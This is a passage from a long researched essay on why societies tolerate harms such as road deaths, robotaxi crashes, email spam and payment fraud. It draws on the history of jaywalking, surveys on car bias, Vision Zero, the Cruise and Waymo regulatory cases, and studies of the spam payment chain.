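Norton argues that the car's takeover of the street was neither a natural evolution nor the choice of a democratic majority. The Cincinnati vote is hard to reconcile with that view. Opponents outspent supporters five to one, but advertising alone probably doesn't explain an 87 percent vote against the measure, which the Central Labor Council and the Academy of Medicine opposed along with the Chamber of Commerce. Supporters won only a third as many votes as they had collected signatures. The vote was about one device in one city and doesn't show that the same voters wanted pedestrians kept off the roadway, but a majority did reject a known way of slowing cars when, by Norton's account, motorists were still a minority. Many of those voters presumably expected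 to benefit from cars without owning one, through trade or deliveries, or hoped to buy one later.

The petition frightened the car industry into organising. Carmakers, dealers and motor clubs, who called themselves "motordom", set out to change what people thought streets were for, and one of their tools was the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. In 1913 a man dressed as Santa Claus had shouted the word at pedestrians through a megaphone in Syracuse. San Francisco put pedestrians on trial in mock outdoor courts in 1920, and Boy Scouts in several cities handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking. At a parade in New York, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

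Los Angeles systematically used ridicule to make pedestrians follow traffic rules. In 1924 a traffic commission dominated by car interests hired a doctoral student, Miller McClintock, to draft an ordinance requiring pedestrians to use crosswalks on downtown streets. The local automobile club had learned that people ignored such rules, so it persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations explained the new ones every night for a week. Police then whistled at offenders instead of fining them, and bystanders laughed them back to the kerb. Other cities copied the code.

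The industry also changed how newspapers counted the dead. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, a manufacturers' group, sent reporters blank accident forms, used the completed forms to decide who was to blame, and gave the papers the resulting statistics. One of its leaders, George Graham, had announced before any forms came back that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. By November 1924, a New York traffic magistrate was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 percent of accidents. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 articles using the word in 1924, against 119 in all years up to 1922. The timing fits his account, though he concedes he can't prove that carmakers' advertising money influenced the two friendliest papers he examined.

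Traffic deaths kept rising, but by 1930 most people agreed, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars. People had come to blame the victim instead of the driver, and percentages had replaced monuments to individual children as the way to record deaths.

### What keeps the toll normal

Most fatal crashes, as Smil noted, kill only one person, so each is local news at most.

Officials still explain the deaths mainly by what individuals did wrong, although they now blame drivers more than pedestrians. NHTSA built its 2026 safety plan around impairment, speeding, distraction and unworn seat belts. These causes are real. Potter reports that of the 39,254 deaths in 2024, 11,904 involved a drunk driver and 11,288 involved speeding. But when police can charge a driver, the road's designer and the car's maker are seldom held responsible. Road deaths also complicate the idea that societies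 suppress a harm when there is someone to blame, because they have tens of thousands of culprits a year and punishing any one of them hardly changes the next year's toll. Having a culprit seems to help suppress a harm only if stopping that person or company would prevent much of it. Driverless cars differ because one company may be responsible for the crashes of a whole fleet.

Insurance also lowers the pressure for change. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and nearly every other state followed. A bereaved family deals with an insurer and often receives money, while drivers share the cost of crashes through their premiums.

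Most voters drive or depend on people who do. Anyone proposing a lower speed limit is asking them to give up time every day for a small reduction in a risk they barely notice.

### Do people judge cars by a different standard?

Psychologists have tried to measure how far people excuse harm from cars that they would condemn elsewhere. In *Motonormativity*, Walker, Tapp and Davis (2023) coined the title word for shared and largely unconscious assumptions that travel is, and must remain, mainly by car. They used an October 2016 YouGov poll of 2,157 British adults. The pollsters randomly gave 1,053 people five statements about driving and the other 1,104 the same statements with a word or two changed. The table shows the pairs, shortened. The measure φ runs from 0, if the wording made no difference to the answers, to 1, if it determined them completely.

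| Statement about driving | Parallel statement | φ |
|---|---|---|
| If someone leaves a car in the street and it gets stolen, that is their own fault and the police shouldn't be expected to act | The same, about belongings left in the street | 0.53 |
| A delivery driver may bend a few safety rules to keep the business profitable | The same, about a chef | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Risk is a natural part of driving, and drivers have to accept that they could be seriously injured | The same, about working | 0.35 |
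| There is no point expecting people to drive less, so society must accept the consequences | The same, about drinking alcohol | 0.23 |
| People shouldn't drive in highly populated areas where others have to breathe the fumes | The same, about smoking | 0.64 |

Seventy-five percent of respondents agreed that people shouldn't smoke where others have to breathe in the smoke, but only 17 percent agreed that people shouldn't drive where others have to breathe in the exhaust. Sixty-five percent of men and 55 percent of women thought drivers had to accept the chance of serious injury, while 38 percent of men and 25 percent of women thought workers did. Walker and colleagues call it objectively nonsensical to judge airborne toxins by their source. They acknowledge that they chose questions likely to reveal a difference.

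Their conclusion goes further than the data, because the paired activities also differ in their benefits. Driving gets people to work and food to shops, whereas smoking in a crowd benefits only the smoker. Someone who weighs benefits against harms could consistently accept exhaust fumes and reject cigarette smoke. Personal benefit explains the non-drivers' answers less well, although they too rely on buses and deliveries. Among people who drove less than once a month, only 31 percent agreed that nobody should drive in crowded areas, compared with 18 percent of drivers.

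Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025) report in *Why do cars get a free ride?* that other researchers repeated the finding in Britain and the United States in 2024. They then surveyed 2,035 people in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, and this time each person answered both versions of every statement. On a seven-point scale, Americans agreed with the smoking statement more than the driving one by 2.42 points, Britons by 2.25 and the Dutch by 1.77. The double standard was only somewhat weaker in the Netherlands, a country known for cycling.

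Two of the five pairs in the new survey showed the opposite pattern. People were less willing to spend non-drivers' taxes on motorists than to spend non-cyclists' taxes on cyclists. They were also slightly less likely to agree that nothing can be done to stop people dying in traffic than to say the same of disease. This second result suggests that people tolerate road deaths without thinking they are inevitable.

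The same survey suggests an obstacle to organising. Two thirds of the American respondents believed they supported travel without a car more strongly than other people in their area did, while 8 percent believed they supported it less. Unless the sample was unusual, most respondents can't be more supportive than their typical neighbour. If they are misjudging their neighbours, many who would favour safer streets may keep quiet because they think they are in a minority.

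### Countries that chose a lower number

In the early 1970s, the Dutch were about as likely to die on the road as Americans. The table gives approximate road deaths per 100,000 people in each year.

| Country | 1971 | 1997 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| Sweden | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| United States | 25 | 16 | 12 |

More than 400 children died on Dutch roads in 1971. One was the six-year-old daughter of Vic Langenhoff, a journalist, who wrote a newspaper article the following year headlined *Stop de Kindermoord* ("Stop the Child Murder"). A pressure group took the headline as its name. Its members occupied accident black spots and closed streets so that children could play in them, and the government later gave the group a subsidy. In 1976, Dutch law recognised the *woonerf*, a residential street where drivers must keep to walking pace. People may walk and play across its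 full width, a right much like the one American pedestrians had lost fifty years earlier.

The campaign doesn't explain the whole fall. In the mid-1970s the Netherlands also introduced a drink-driving limit, compulsory seat belts and lower speed limits outside towns, and the 1973 oil crisis gave the government a separate reason to discourage driving. American states adopted many of the same measures, some much later, and their death rate also fell, but by about half, compared with five sixths in the Netherlands. Fewer than 20 Dutch children died on the roads in 2010.

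In October 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy with the long-term aim that nobody should die or be seriously injured in traffic. Road users must follow the rules, but when they fail to, those who design and run the roads must make changes so that such mistakes do not kill. Engineers therefore set speeds by what a human body can survive, about 30 kilometres an hour where cars mix with pedestrians, and put cable barriers down the middle of rural roads to prevent head-on crashes. The road authority investigates every fatal crash, an approach closer to how governments treat air accidents than to a police report and an insurance claim.

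Sweden's death rate had already more than halved between 1971 and 1997, so the policy did not start the decline. The government hoped to halve the number of deaths by 2007, but it fell by only about an eighth. Most of the improvement since 1997 came after 2007. From 1997 to 2023, the Swedish rate fell by nearly two thirds and the American rate by less than a quarter. At Sweden's 2023 rate, the United States would have had roughly 7,000 road deaths that year instead of 41,025. Part of the gap is because Americans drive further, but how far people must drive depends partly on how governments build roads and towns.

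People in both of the safer countries still drive, and some die on the roads every year. These countries settled on a lower number of deaths and reached it with methods that American engineers also knew. Feasibility therefore explains why no country has reached zero, but not why the American rate is several times the Swedish one.

Both campaigns moved responsibility away from the victim. The Dutch protesters blamed drivers and the officials who had given the streets over to them, while Swedish policy put the final responsibility on the people who run the road system. The Dutch campaign presented the dead as children with names and grieving parents. Sweden's Vision Zero was largely the work of officials and safety experts, who argued from the total number of deaths and the physics of collisions. A country can therefore come to tolerate fewer deaths without a focus on identified victims. Such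 a focus is also not enough by itself, since American cities in the 1920s had monuments to dead children and still gave the streets to cars.

In July 2026, members of the United Nations adopted a declaration that commits them to a "safe system" approach, which shares Sweden's premise that people will always make mistakes on the road. On the same day, WHO's director-general said that no road death is acceptable. The target is to halve road deaths from their 2021 level by 2030.

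## Crashes by driverless cars

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, uses the same streets as other cars and injures people in the same ways, but a company is responsible for how it drives. Comparing how people respond to robotaxi crashes and to ordinary crashes therefore comes close to isolating the effect of a culpable actor. But robotaxis are also new, and people may be reacting to that rather than to the company.

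### Uber and the death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the federal government, found that the operator had been looking down at her phone until about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

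Uber relied on that operator to brake in an emergency. It had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and Uber's own system could not brake automatically, the Arizona broadcaster AZPM reported. Uber also had not programmed the system to recognise jaywalkers, according to investigators' documents that Fortune (2019) described. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and carmakers had taught American cities a century earlier to blame pedestrians who did so.

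The board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and it listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. Its chairman said the crash was the last link in a chain of decisions by an organisation that "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

Experiments suggest that many people would divide the blame much as the board did. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge imaginary crashes in ordinary cars, fully autonomous cars, and cars with shared control, where either a human drove and a machine could override, or the reverse. When the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it, participants consistently blamed the human more than the machine, whichever of them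 was the main driver. When the second driver overrode a main driver who was doing nothing wrong, participants mostly blamed the second driver, and blamed a human about as much as a machine.

These results are evidence against the idea that people blame the company whenever one is involved. But they may not apply to robotaxis, which have no human driver to take the larger share of the blame.

Investigators mainly faulted one inattentive person for Herzberg's death, but the consequences went further. Uber halted its road tests after the crash, resumed them on a smaller scale that December, and sold its driverless unit in December 2020. AZPM reported that the crash also forced other companies to slow down. If an ordinary driver looking at a phone had killed Herzberg, the consequences would probably have ended with that driver.

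### Cruise and what it told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Mission Local (2023) reported that the dragging was the major source of her injuries, so the software's mistake probably did more harm than the first driver did.

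On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits that let Cruise run cars without a human driver. Cruise said the department's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The department also called the cars "not safe for the public's operation" in its order, The Drive reported. Cruise denied misleading investigators, but the San Francisco Chronicle said the video Cruise had shown its reporters cut off early.

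Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm found no intentional deception and blamed the omission of vital information on technical difficulties, bad judgment and a failure of leadership. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out in a comment published through Stanford that Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, were both clients of the firm, and that the firm's report contained almost nothing about General Motors' role. The finding on intent therefore deserves some caution.

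By January 2024, Cruise had paused its driverless service everywhere, its chief executive had resigned, and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, according to Michigan Public (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition, so the crash doesn't fully explain the exit.

A later crash helps separate the effect of the injury from the effect of what Cruise told regulators. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a robotaxi in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports. The robotaxi belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The man died, while the woman in San Francisco had survived. Yet Waymo kept operating in Dallas, where it had opened its service to the general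 public a few days before the crash, and it opened its Houston service to everyone that month.

The severity of the injury therefore can't explain why Cruise lost its driverless permits. The remaining differences are that the Cruise car made the injury worse through its own manoeuvre and that the company left this manoeuvre out of its account. The omission seems to have mattered a great deal, since the DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after a crash it knew about. But when the DMV learned of the omission, it also learned of the dragging, so the timing can't show which of the two led it to act. KQED also reported growing public opposition and several other recent crashes involving Cruise cars. Most plausibly, the dragging would have brought some restriction by itself, and by failing to disclose it, Cruise lost the trust it needed to keep running cars with nobody at the wheel.

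### Waymo's safety record

Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas without a human driver. The table shows crash rates published by Waymo, which include every crash regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas |
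|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, and 841 more with any injury. The human figures cover everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars, so they do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. They also leave out freeways. Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for those not reported to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data.

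In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent. The driverless cars had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS did the analysis independently, but the mileage data came from Waymo, which also quotes the institute's research chief under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

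Neither comparison is very informative about deaths, because at the national rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three over the total distance Waymo has driven. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, and the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them. One was the crash in Dallas, another was a collision in San Francisco between an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles, and the third was in Arizona, where a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and landed in the road.

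In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk from either self-driving or ordinary cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally acceptable. Waymo's injury rate is already between five and six times lower than that of human drivers, while the institute's figure for all reportable crashes is about three times lower. Waymo would therefore meet the respondents' standard on injuries, but it has still spent much of 2026 under investigation.

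### Investigations without injuries

On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. In its investigation of the Waymo, the NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the stopped bus, including the Waymo, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

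This may be partly a double standard, but Waymo's cars also appeared to share a fault that the company could correct everywhere, whereas the other five drivers at the bus had each made a separate mistake. Austin's school district had reported several such incidents since the start of the school year, and Waymo had already recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct the fault. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the agency came after Waymo said the new software was fully in place, although Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

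Waymo's freeway service had the same problem. In April and May 2026, its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. The company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway. The DMV banned Waymo from all California freeways on 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

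Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department acted because road workers were in danger and because an earlier restriction and an earlier fix had failed. The department could block Waymo's robotaxis from freeways with a single order, but it could not stop every human driver who ignores cones that way.

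Even minor injuries can bring federal investigations. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo hit her after braking from 17 miles an hour to under 6. She had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital. Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA, and both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. Waymo's model estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). If the company's estimate is roughly right, the agencies were investigating a crash that most human drivers would have made worse. Waymo's service continued during the investigations.

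### How much is novelty?

Crashes by driverless cars seem to get some of their attention because the technology is new. When a woman in Los Angeles was critically injured in July 2026, ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) named the company in its headline, although Waymo said that another car had struck her before swerving into its robotaxi. In late 2025, a Waymo ran over KitKat, a popular San Francisco shop cat, and weeks later another hit a dog. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that the incidents led to protests and that a city supervisor asked state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether to allow driverless cars in their communities. Human drivers also kill pets, but they don't belong to a fleet that residents could vote to ban.

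Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the national association of state highway safety officials, complained that people had expected driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands a year (*New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

If novelty were the main cause, the response should soften as people get used to the cars. It probably has among customers. Waymo says it carried more than 100,000 riders in Houston before opening the service to everyone, and parents in Nashville can now let 13-year-olds ride alone. Reported Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as the fleet grew, yet the company kept expanding there. More than 80 percent of this year's crashes in the county caused no apparent injury, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*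 (2026) found that the crash rate per mile was falling. This evidence reflects use rather than opinion, and it is a poor guide to the views of people who share the street with the cars but never ride in them.

Regulators have become more selective rather than relaxing in the same way. California stopped all of Cruise's driverless operations in 2023, but in 2026 it left Waymo free to run driverless cars on city streets. That restraint may be partly due to Waymo's better record and fuller reporting rather than familiarity with driverless cars. Regulators responded more strictly over time when a fault recurred.

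NHTSA also orders or oversees recalls of ordinary cars when a manufacturer's defect makes them dangerous, so novelty isn't needed to explain why a shared software fault leads to a recall. A company's involvement doesn't explain it by itself either, since the same agency let carmakers delay automatic braking. In the crashes that such braking would prevent, a driver makes the first mistake, and officials can blame the driver for the death. A robotaxi has no such driver, and one order can change how thousands of cars behave. Together, these two differences probably explain most of the gap in how regulators treat robotaxis and ordinary cars, while novelty explains more of the headlines and the anger over a cat.

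## Email spam

Someone who opens an unwanted email usually can't tell who sent it, whereas regulators know which company to contact when a robotaxi crashes. But the recipient loses only a few seconds and is in no physical danger. Spam has lasted, and it combines several of the features that might explain why societies tolerate some harms.

Spam, including scams, phishing and messages that carry malware, still made up 44.99 percent of the world's email traffic in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). Another company, MessageLabs, put the share at about 76 percent in early 2009, as eWeek reported. The two companies see different mail, so the figures don't reliably show a trend.

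### What spam costs each person

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, less than the $50 billion often cited. It put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertise at about $200 million, so spam cost other people roughly $100 for every dollar it brought in.

The economist Joshua Gans breaks down the cost of spam in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012). The larger part is users' time, which Rao and Reiley put at $14 billion a year. They assumed that each message that gets past the filters takes five seconds to deal with, and they valued that time at $25 an hour, or about 3.5 cents a message. Their total implies about 1.1 billion such messages a day. Gans asked other people and found that dealing with a message took more like one second. The rest of the cost is $6.5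 billion for anti-spam technology, which Gans calls a guess and compares to the yearly revenue of the security firm Symantec.

| | Five seconds a message | One second a message |
|---|---|---|
| Users' time | $14 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Technology | $6.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Total | $20.5 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Cost per dollar of spam revenue (at $200 million) | about $100 | about $47 |

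Gans puts the spammers' gains at around $300 million, which would lower the two ratios to about 68 and 31. The abstract assigns the $20 billion in losses to Americans, but Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes a passage from the article that treats it as a worldwide total. The estimate could therefore be off by a factor of a few. But even the lowest ratio is high, and Gans notes that the published ratio far exceeds those for driving and car theft.

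The revenue figure relies on work by computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' networks. In a 2008 study, researchers took over part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and altered 345 million of its pharmacy advertisements to count the responses. Blacklists blocked about three quarters of the messages. The remaining 82 million produced 28 attempted purchases, or one in three million, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Rao and Reiley. Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam* reports that the orders were worth $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5 percent of the network, which implies revenue of about $7,000 a day for the whole campaign.

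Almost nobody campaigns against a loss like this because each person's share is so small. If the whole $14 billion of lost time had fallen on the roughly 314 million Americans in 2012, each would have lost about $45 a year, or 18 seconds a day. In Olson's terms, one person's share of the benefit from ending spam, F × V, would have been $45. Two hours spent tracing a spammer or writing to Congress, at $25 an hour, would have cost $50, which is more than that person would have gained in a year even if the effort had ended all spam. With Gans's figure of one second per message, anything over about 21 minutes of effort a year would have cost more than it could gain.

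### How filters kept the loss small

Rao and Reiley estimated that without firms' investment in filtering, users would receive 100 times as much spam and the loss would exceed $1 trillion a year. They did not take the number literally, because people would probably stop using email first. In the calculation above, 18 seconds a day would become half an hour, which would have given people good reason to demand government action. Filters are much of the reason each person's loss is so small, so it is hard to treat diffuse loss and private mitigation as separate explanations for why societies tolerate spam.

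Filtering hid most spam from recipients, but spammers kept sending it. Conversable Economist describes how they adapted. When filters used complaints from users to recognise certain words, spammers misspelled those words. They also used accounts under their control to vote that their messages were "not spam". In four months of Yahoo data from 2009, 63 percent of such votes came from users who had never marked a message as spam. Email providers required people to pass a CAPTCHA, a test that involves typing out distorted text, before opening an account. Spammers hired workers to solve the tests, and the advertised pay fell from nearly $10 per thousand in 2007 to $1 in 2009. Many legitimate users struggled with the harder versions.

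Gans doubted that the companies supplying the protection wanted a permanent solution. Security firms earn money from the continuing fight against spam, and large email providers gain an advantage over smaller rivals because filters work better at scale. But in March 2011 Microsoft, which ran one of the largest email services, worked with the drug company Pfizer, the security firm FireEye and researchers at the University of Washington to shut down Rustock, the largest spam-sending network on record. They obtained court orders in the United States and the Netherlands and seized its control servers, and global spam fell by about a third.

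### What Congress attempted

The main American law on spam is the CAN-SPAM Act, which Congress passed in December 2003. It allows a business to send unsolicited commercial email to any number of people, provided that it uses accurate sender details and subject lines, identifies the message as an advertisement, gives a postal address, and stops emailing a recipient within ten business days of being asked. The Act also created criminal penalties for methods such as sending bulk email through someone else's computer without permission. By the official-aim marker, the Act aims to manage spam, since a sender who follows the rules may continue indefinitely.

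Congress let federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers sue spammers, but gave ordinary recipients no right to sue. It also overrode most state spam laws, including a California law that was about to take effect. That law would have banned commercial email sent without consent and let recipients claim $1,000 a message. Suing over a message that wastes 3.5 cents of someone's time isn't worthwhile, but suing for $1,000 might be if the sender has a known address and some money. Many spammers have neither, so the California law might have caught mostly careless legitimate advertisers.

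The Act also required the Federal Trade Commission to plan a national do-not-email list, like the do-not-call list for telephones. In 2004 the commission advised against it, because spammers could have used the list to find working addresses.

Researchers were publishing tests of statistical spam filters by 2000, so private protection was already developing when Congress chose this mild approach. This timing is consistent with filters having lowered the pressure on the state to act, but it can't show how much Congress would have done without them.

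### The McColo shutdown

In November 2008, the world's spam briefly fell by more than half after McColo, a web-hosting firm in San Jose, California, was disconnected from the internet. McColo's servers controlled hijacked computers around the world, which researchers believed sent more than 75 percent of all spam. Brian Krebs, who wrote about security for the Washington Post, spent several months collecting evidence about the firm. He then contacted the two main companies that connected it to the internet, and they cut it off on 11 November. Spam fell almost at once, according to Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008).

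After the McColo shutdown, the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus saw attempted deliveries fall by about 60 percent. Other reports ranged from 5 to 90 percent, and Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge studied the email arriving at a medium-sized internet provider and found that some recipients did not see the full drop, and that some anti-spam methods became less effective after the shutdown (Virus Bulletin, *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients*, 2009). People with good filters may therefore have noticed little difference and had little reason to ask for more shutdowns.

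McColo regained a connection through the carrier Telia for a few hours, and the computers it controlled started sending spam again before Telia cancelled the connection. Overall spam volume began to rise after two weeks and regained its old level in about four months, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Google dated the full recovery to the second half of March 2009, while MessageLabs put it in February. A member of Google's security team said the data suggested that spammers were adopting new strategies to avoid another such shutdown.

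The shutdown needed no new law and cost very little, but it doesn't show that suppression was feasible. Spammers rebuilt within months, so someone would have had to keep finding and disconnecting their hosts, and each round would have given the spammers another chance to learn.

### The banks that took the money

Spammers who sell goods also need a way to collect payment, which proved harder to replace than a host. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. They traced these to the shops behind them and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, herbal products, replica luxury goods and software. One advertisement for Viagra led to a pharmacy site on a computer in Brazil. The payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

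The researchers obtained transaction details for 76 purchases, which had gone through only 13 banks. They then estimated how much spam would lose its support if defenders removed the leading suppliers at each stage.

| What the seller needs | Share held by the leading suppliers | How easily the seller can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of advertised domains | Names cost under $1 each in bulk, from about 900 registrars |
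| Web hosting | One Romanian provider had just over 10% of web servers | Thousands of providers, with new hosts available on demand |
| Bank to accept card payments | Three banks served over 95% of advertised goods | Days or weeks of checks, with setup fees and few willing banks |

Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for another four months, and the banks remained a bottleneck. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but the researchers saw only one new bank.

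Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to settle certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. Undercover buyers could update a blacklist of those banks faster than sellers could open new accounts. American card issuers already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way, but the researchers expected serious political difficulties.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how the owners of the copied brands soon used the same weak point. In 2010, they negotiated a complaint process with the payment companies and the White House official responsible for intellectual property enforcement. A brand owner could buy a counterfeit online and send the evidence to a card network, which would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act or face fines. In June 2011, Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk merchants, raised its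 fines, and required banks that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital. In September, the International Anti-Counterfeiting Coalition, a trade group, announced a single portal for its members' complaints.

The card networks usually closed a seller's account within a month of a complaint, according to reporting by Krebs quoted in Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers*. Closure could be expensive, because banks commonly held back 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days and could keep it if the seller broke the rules. McCoy and colleagues found that a focused campaign had decimated online sales of counterfeit software paid for by credit card. A less careful campaign against pharmacies did less damage, but some sellers still closed, some turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and fewer orders went through. Several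 of the researchers had worked on the earlier study that proposed attacking payments, so they were partly testing their own idea. They measured the effects on sales and sellers, so their results don't show whether fewer messages were sent.

Olson's argument predicts this pattern. A software company that loses sales to pirated copies has a large stake and can easily afford a few test purchases. Krebs on Security (2012) suggested that brand owners might achieve more this way than Congress could with stricter laws. But brand owners wanted to stop the sale of counterfeits, and spam mattered to them only because it advertised those goods. They had no trademark claim against a herbal supplement sold under its own name, and fraudsters who send messages to steal money or passwords may not need a merchant account.

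Sellers also adapted. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a 2016 conference talk, describes middlemen who had begun to specialise in keeping card payments open for shops selling counterfeits. Brand owners therefore had to keep complaining, and Visa still accepted their complaints in 2026, according to its *Report Brand Abuse*.

The payment studies weaken the explanation that spam survives because nobody can identify a culprit. Even if the sender was impossible to find, researchers could buy a single packet of pills and see which bank took the money. Governments still could not easily punish that bank. Levchenko and colleagues noted that the sales may have been legal in the countries where some of the banks operated.

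The studies also help test the claim that people put up with spam because they value open email. Gans argued that $8 billion to $20 billion a year may be the price of a system in which strangers can write to each other. That is a fair objection to charging senders for each message. Rao and Reiley also doubted that proposal, because spammers could hijack accounts and use them to collect the fees. Gans's argument is a much weaker objection to blocking payments to a few banks, which would leave email as open as before. Spammers claimed to meet a real need in the West for their goods, though, and their customers might have missed the cheap pills.

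## Payment fraud and scam compounds

Fraud can take far more from one person than spam does, and its victims get nothing in return, whereas at least some of the spammers' customers received their pills. Fraud is now the most common crime in England and Wales, yet few of the people who commit it ever face a court. This suggests that societies tolerate some fraud that takes a person's savings, as well as losses that are small and scattered.

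The Office for National Statistics interviews people about crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they told the police. ONS estimates that individuals suffered 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, about 46 percent of the 9.7 million crimes in its headline count. That count also includes theft, violence and criminal damage but leaves out sexual offences, stalking and harassment. Theft has fallen by 77 percent since its peak in 1995, while fraud has risen by 34 percent since the year to March 2017, when comparable figures begin.

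Victims don't report most of these frauds to the authorities. The public made 348,944 reports directly to Report Fraud, the national reporting service, or about one for every thirteen frauds in the survey. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, passed on about a million more reports.

### Large losses, few prosecutions

According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), criminals stole £1.28 billion in 4.06 million confirmed cases of payment fraud in 2025, or about £315 a case, although one victim can account for several cases. They took a little over half of the money, £703.4 million, by using cards or accounts without the owners' permission (Payment Expert, 2026). They took the other £576.4 million through authorised push payment scams, which trick people into sending the money themselves, for instance to a fake investment firm or an invented romantic partner.

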